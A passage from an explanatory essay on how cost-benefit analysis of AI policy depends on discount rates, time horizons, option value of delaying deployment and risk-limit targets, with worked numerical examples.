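The main argument for several rates is that a single figure hides a real disagreement. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, proposed that analysts consider testing every project without the wealth effect, which would show decision-makers what happens if people get richer much more slowly than expected. A single official rate also gives great power to whoever sets it. For example, readers who see only the latest US estimate of the social cost of carbon can't tell how much of its change from one administration to the next came from new evidence.

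Cerruti (2026), in *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, supports one lower rate for all projects but would show a range of results where future prices are unknown. For example, an analyst could let the value of an environmental benefit rise by 1%, 2% or 5% a year. The same method would suit the value of preventing a death. At a 3% discount rate, preventing a death in 30 years would then be worth 56%, 75% or 178% as much as preventing one now.

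The dispute over discount rates hardly matters for short policies. CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting* describes a policy that costs £100 a year for five years and returns £100 a year for 15 years. The policy's ratio of benefits to costs is similar at all three discount rates tested.

For longer policies, the horizon can matter more than the discount rate, so testing only the rate can miss the more important assumption. O'Mahony (2021), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the environment*, values a benefit of $1,000 a year at different rates and horizons. Over 25 years it is worth $17,442 at 3% and $25,000 with no discounting. Over 50 years at 3% it is worth $25,759, so doubling the horizon adds slightly more value than removing the discount rate.

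Freeman and Groom's argument assumes that analysts know every possible outcome and can give each one a single probability. They can't do this for AI catastrophe, since published estimates of its probability differ enormously. But that is a reason to test different probabilities, which Freeman and Groom's advice allows. Publishing the undiscounted yearly figures would also meet much of the demand for openness, because critics could redo the calculation with a discount rate other than the one the government used for its decision.

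### Errors to look for

One common error is to count costs and benefits over different spans, as Jones's formula for safety research does. A cost stated per year next to a benefit stated as a total is a warning sign, and readers can check by adding up the yearly figures. The error is harder to see in an analysis of delay that values each death prevented at $11.8 million, a figure that covers decades of later life, but counts only ten years of lost growth.

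Another error is to compare policies over different horizons. This can happen by accident because official guidance often sets the horizon by sector. O'Mahony reports that European Commission guidance uses 10 years for productive industry, 25 for roads and 30 for rail. At a 3% discount rate, the same yearly benefit is worth 2.3 times as much over 30 years as over 10. An analyst who compares a subsidy for AI companies with a safety programme should end both evaluations in the same year.

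Applying different discount rates to different projects can distort a comparison in the same way. Cerruti opposes a special low rate for transformational projects partly because ordinary projects can also have long-term costs. An airport expansion, for instance, causes emissions for decades, and a higher rate would make the cost of those emissions look too small.

Ending an analysis just before the benefits arrive can reverse the result. This happened in the first version of the audit rule, where the whole benefit came in year 20 and stopping in year 19 left it out. It is a warning sign if large benefits are due soon after the last year counted and the analyst has added no terminal value. Supporters of a policy can make the opposite mistake by stopping before its costs arrive. Neither mistake is necessarily deliberate. The Commission's horizons, for example, are based on a project's financial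 life, not on how long it affects people's welfare.

Readers would find it hard to prove that an analyst picked a discount rate to reach a known answer, but they can calculate the rate at which the result changes. With benefits spread over years 11 to 30, the audit rule passes at any rate below about 4.9%. If an agency rejected it at 5% without explaining why it had departed from the official 3% and 7%, readers would have good reason to ask why it chose that rate. They should also check whether the agency uses the same rate for similar policies, and whether it has counted the risk of extinction twice, in both the discount rate and the forecast benefits.

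### Keeping the choice open

Many analyses compare acting now with never acting, but the government could also decide later. If a loss can't be undone and waiting brings information, the ability to decide later has its own value, which economists call option value.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let an AI system run the electricity grid. The system would bring gains of $20 billion in the first period and, if it is safe, another $100 billion in the second. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would instead cause $300 billion of damage in the second period. The decision can't be reversed once the system is in use. If the government waits one period, tests will show whether the system has the flaw. All amounts are present values.

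| Choice | If safe (80%) | If flawed (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 120 | −280 | 40 |
| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as deploying now, but an analysis that compares only the first and last rows favours deploying now. Waiting gives up $20 billion of early gains and avoids an expected loss of $60 billion. The $100 billion of later gains doesn't affect the choice, because the government gets it either way if the system is safe, so the analyst doesn't need to know how long those gains would last. Waiting is better at any horizon long enough to include a third of the damage, but an analysis that stops after the first period still gets the wrong answer.

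Waiting loses its advantage if the decision is reversible or the tests don't work. If operators could switch the system off before the flaw did any damage, deploying now would be worth $100 billion. If the tests revealed nothing, waiting would be worth only $20 billion. Waiting is the better choice only if the tests catch the flaw at least a third of the time.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology that improves by 2% a year or a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that such a disaster will ever happen. If it does, it happens after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology then can't switch back, and they suffer yearly damage of one to five times their output.

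Every year without a disaster is evidence that there won't be one. In the model, the probability of a future disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to 3% after 40. Sectors should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

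Faster improvement delays full adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. At 3.8% growth and a 4% discount rate, the present value of the yearly damage shrinks by only 0.2% a year, so the total present value of permanent damage is 500 times the initial yearly damage.

This result depends on the horizon. If the analyst keeps Acemoglu and Lensman's adoption rule but counts only 30 years of gains and losses after a disaster, full adoption takes about 29 years at 2.6% growth and 19 years at 3.8%. Gradual adoption is still best, but full adoption now comes sooner when the technology improves faster.

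Two other assumptions favour waiting. The first is that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so the economy loses little by waiting at first. The second is that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not they use the technology. Gans (2024) examines how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, and the answer depends heavily on how people learn about those harms. If harms appear only in use, people learn little by waiting, and faster adoption would reveal problems sooner. This is a stronger reason to adopt faster when people can easily stop using the technology.

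Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a policy they call a regulatory sandbox, which could work in either case. Sectors with little potential for damage may adopt the technology freely, while the government keeps it out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen. Their model supports some regulation of this kind because companies bear only part of the damage and so adopt too quickly. But delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of people whom AI-developed medicine would have saved, and the analyst has to count those too.

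### Setting a limit on risk

A government can also set a limit on risk and look for the cheapest way to stay within it. Some governments set carbon prices this way. Their analysts start from an emissions target and calculate the price needed to meet it, instead of estimating centuries of damage from each tonne. Peres reports that the UK adopted this approach after the *Stern Review* and that France uses a similar one. Stern and the economist Joseph Stiglitz recommended a global price of $50 to $100 a tonne for 2030, although they later decided this was too low. The discount rate matters much less in these calculations because they leave out the distant damage.

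For AI, suppose that the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade is 1% and that the government wants to lower it to 0.5%. It can choose from three measures, whose effects add up:

| Measure | Cut in risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 0.1 percentage points | $5 billion |
| Safety research | 0.2 | $40 billion |
| Delaying deployment | 0.4 | $300 billion |

The cheapest way to meet the limit is to combine audits with delay, which costs $305 billion. If the limit were 0.7%, audits and research would be enough, at a cost of $45 billion. The analyst can find the cheapest option without deciding how much future generations count, but the cost of delay depends on how many years of lost growth the analyst includes.

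Critics of target-based carbon prices, whom Peres cites, object that setting a target avoids the hard question of how much weight to give future welfare. Whoever sets the limit still has to answer it, perhaps without saying so. In the AI example, tightening the limit from 0.7% to 0.5% costs another $260 billion. If the catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, the tighter limit saves 680,000 lives in expectation, at about $380,000 each. If the analyst publishes that figure, readers can judge whether the limit is too loose or too strict.

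Peres accepts that governments need estimates of future damage when they choose a target. But 196 states already chose a climate target when they signed the Paris Agreement, and analysts can work from that target.

AI policy has no such agreement. It would also be harder to tell whether a country was meeting its target, because nobody can measure whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.5% or 0.7% the way governments can measure tonnes of emissions. Regulators would have to set limits on something they can observe, such as a system's performance in safety tests, and then estimate how much risk remains when a system passes.
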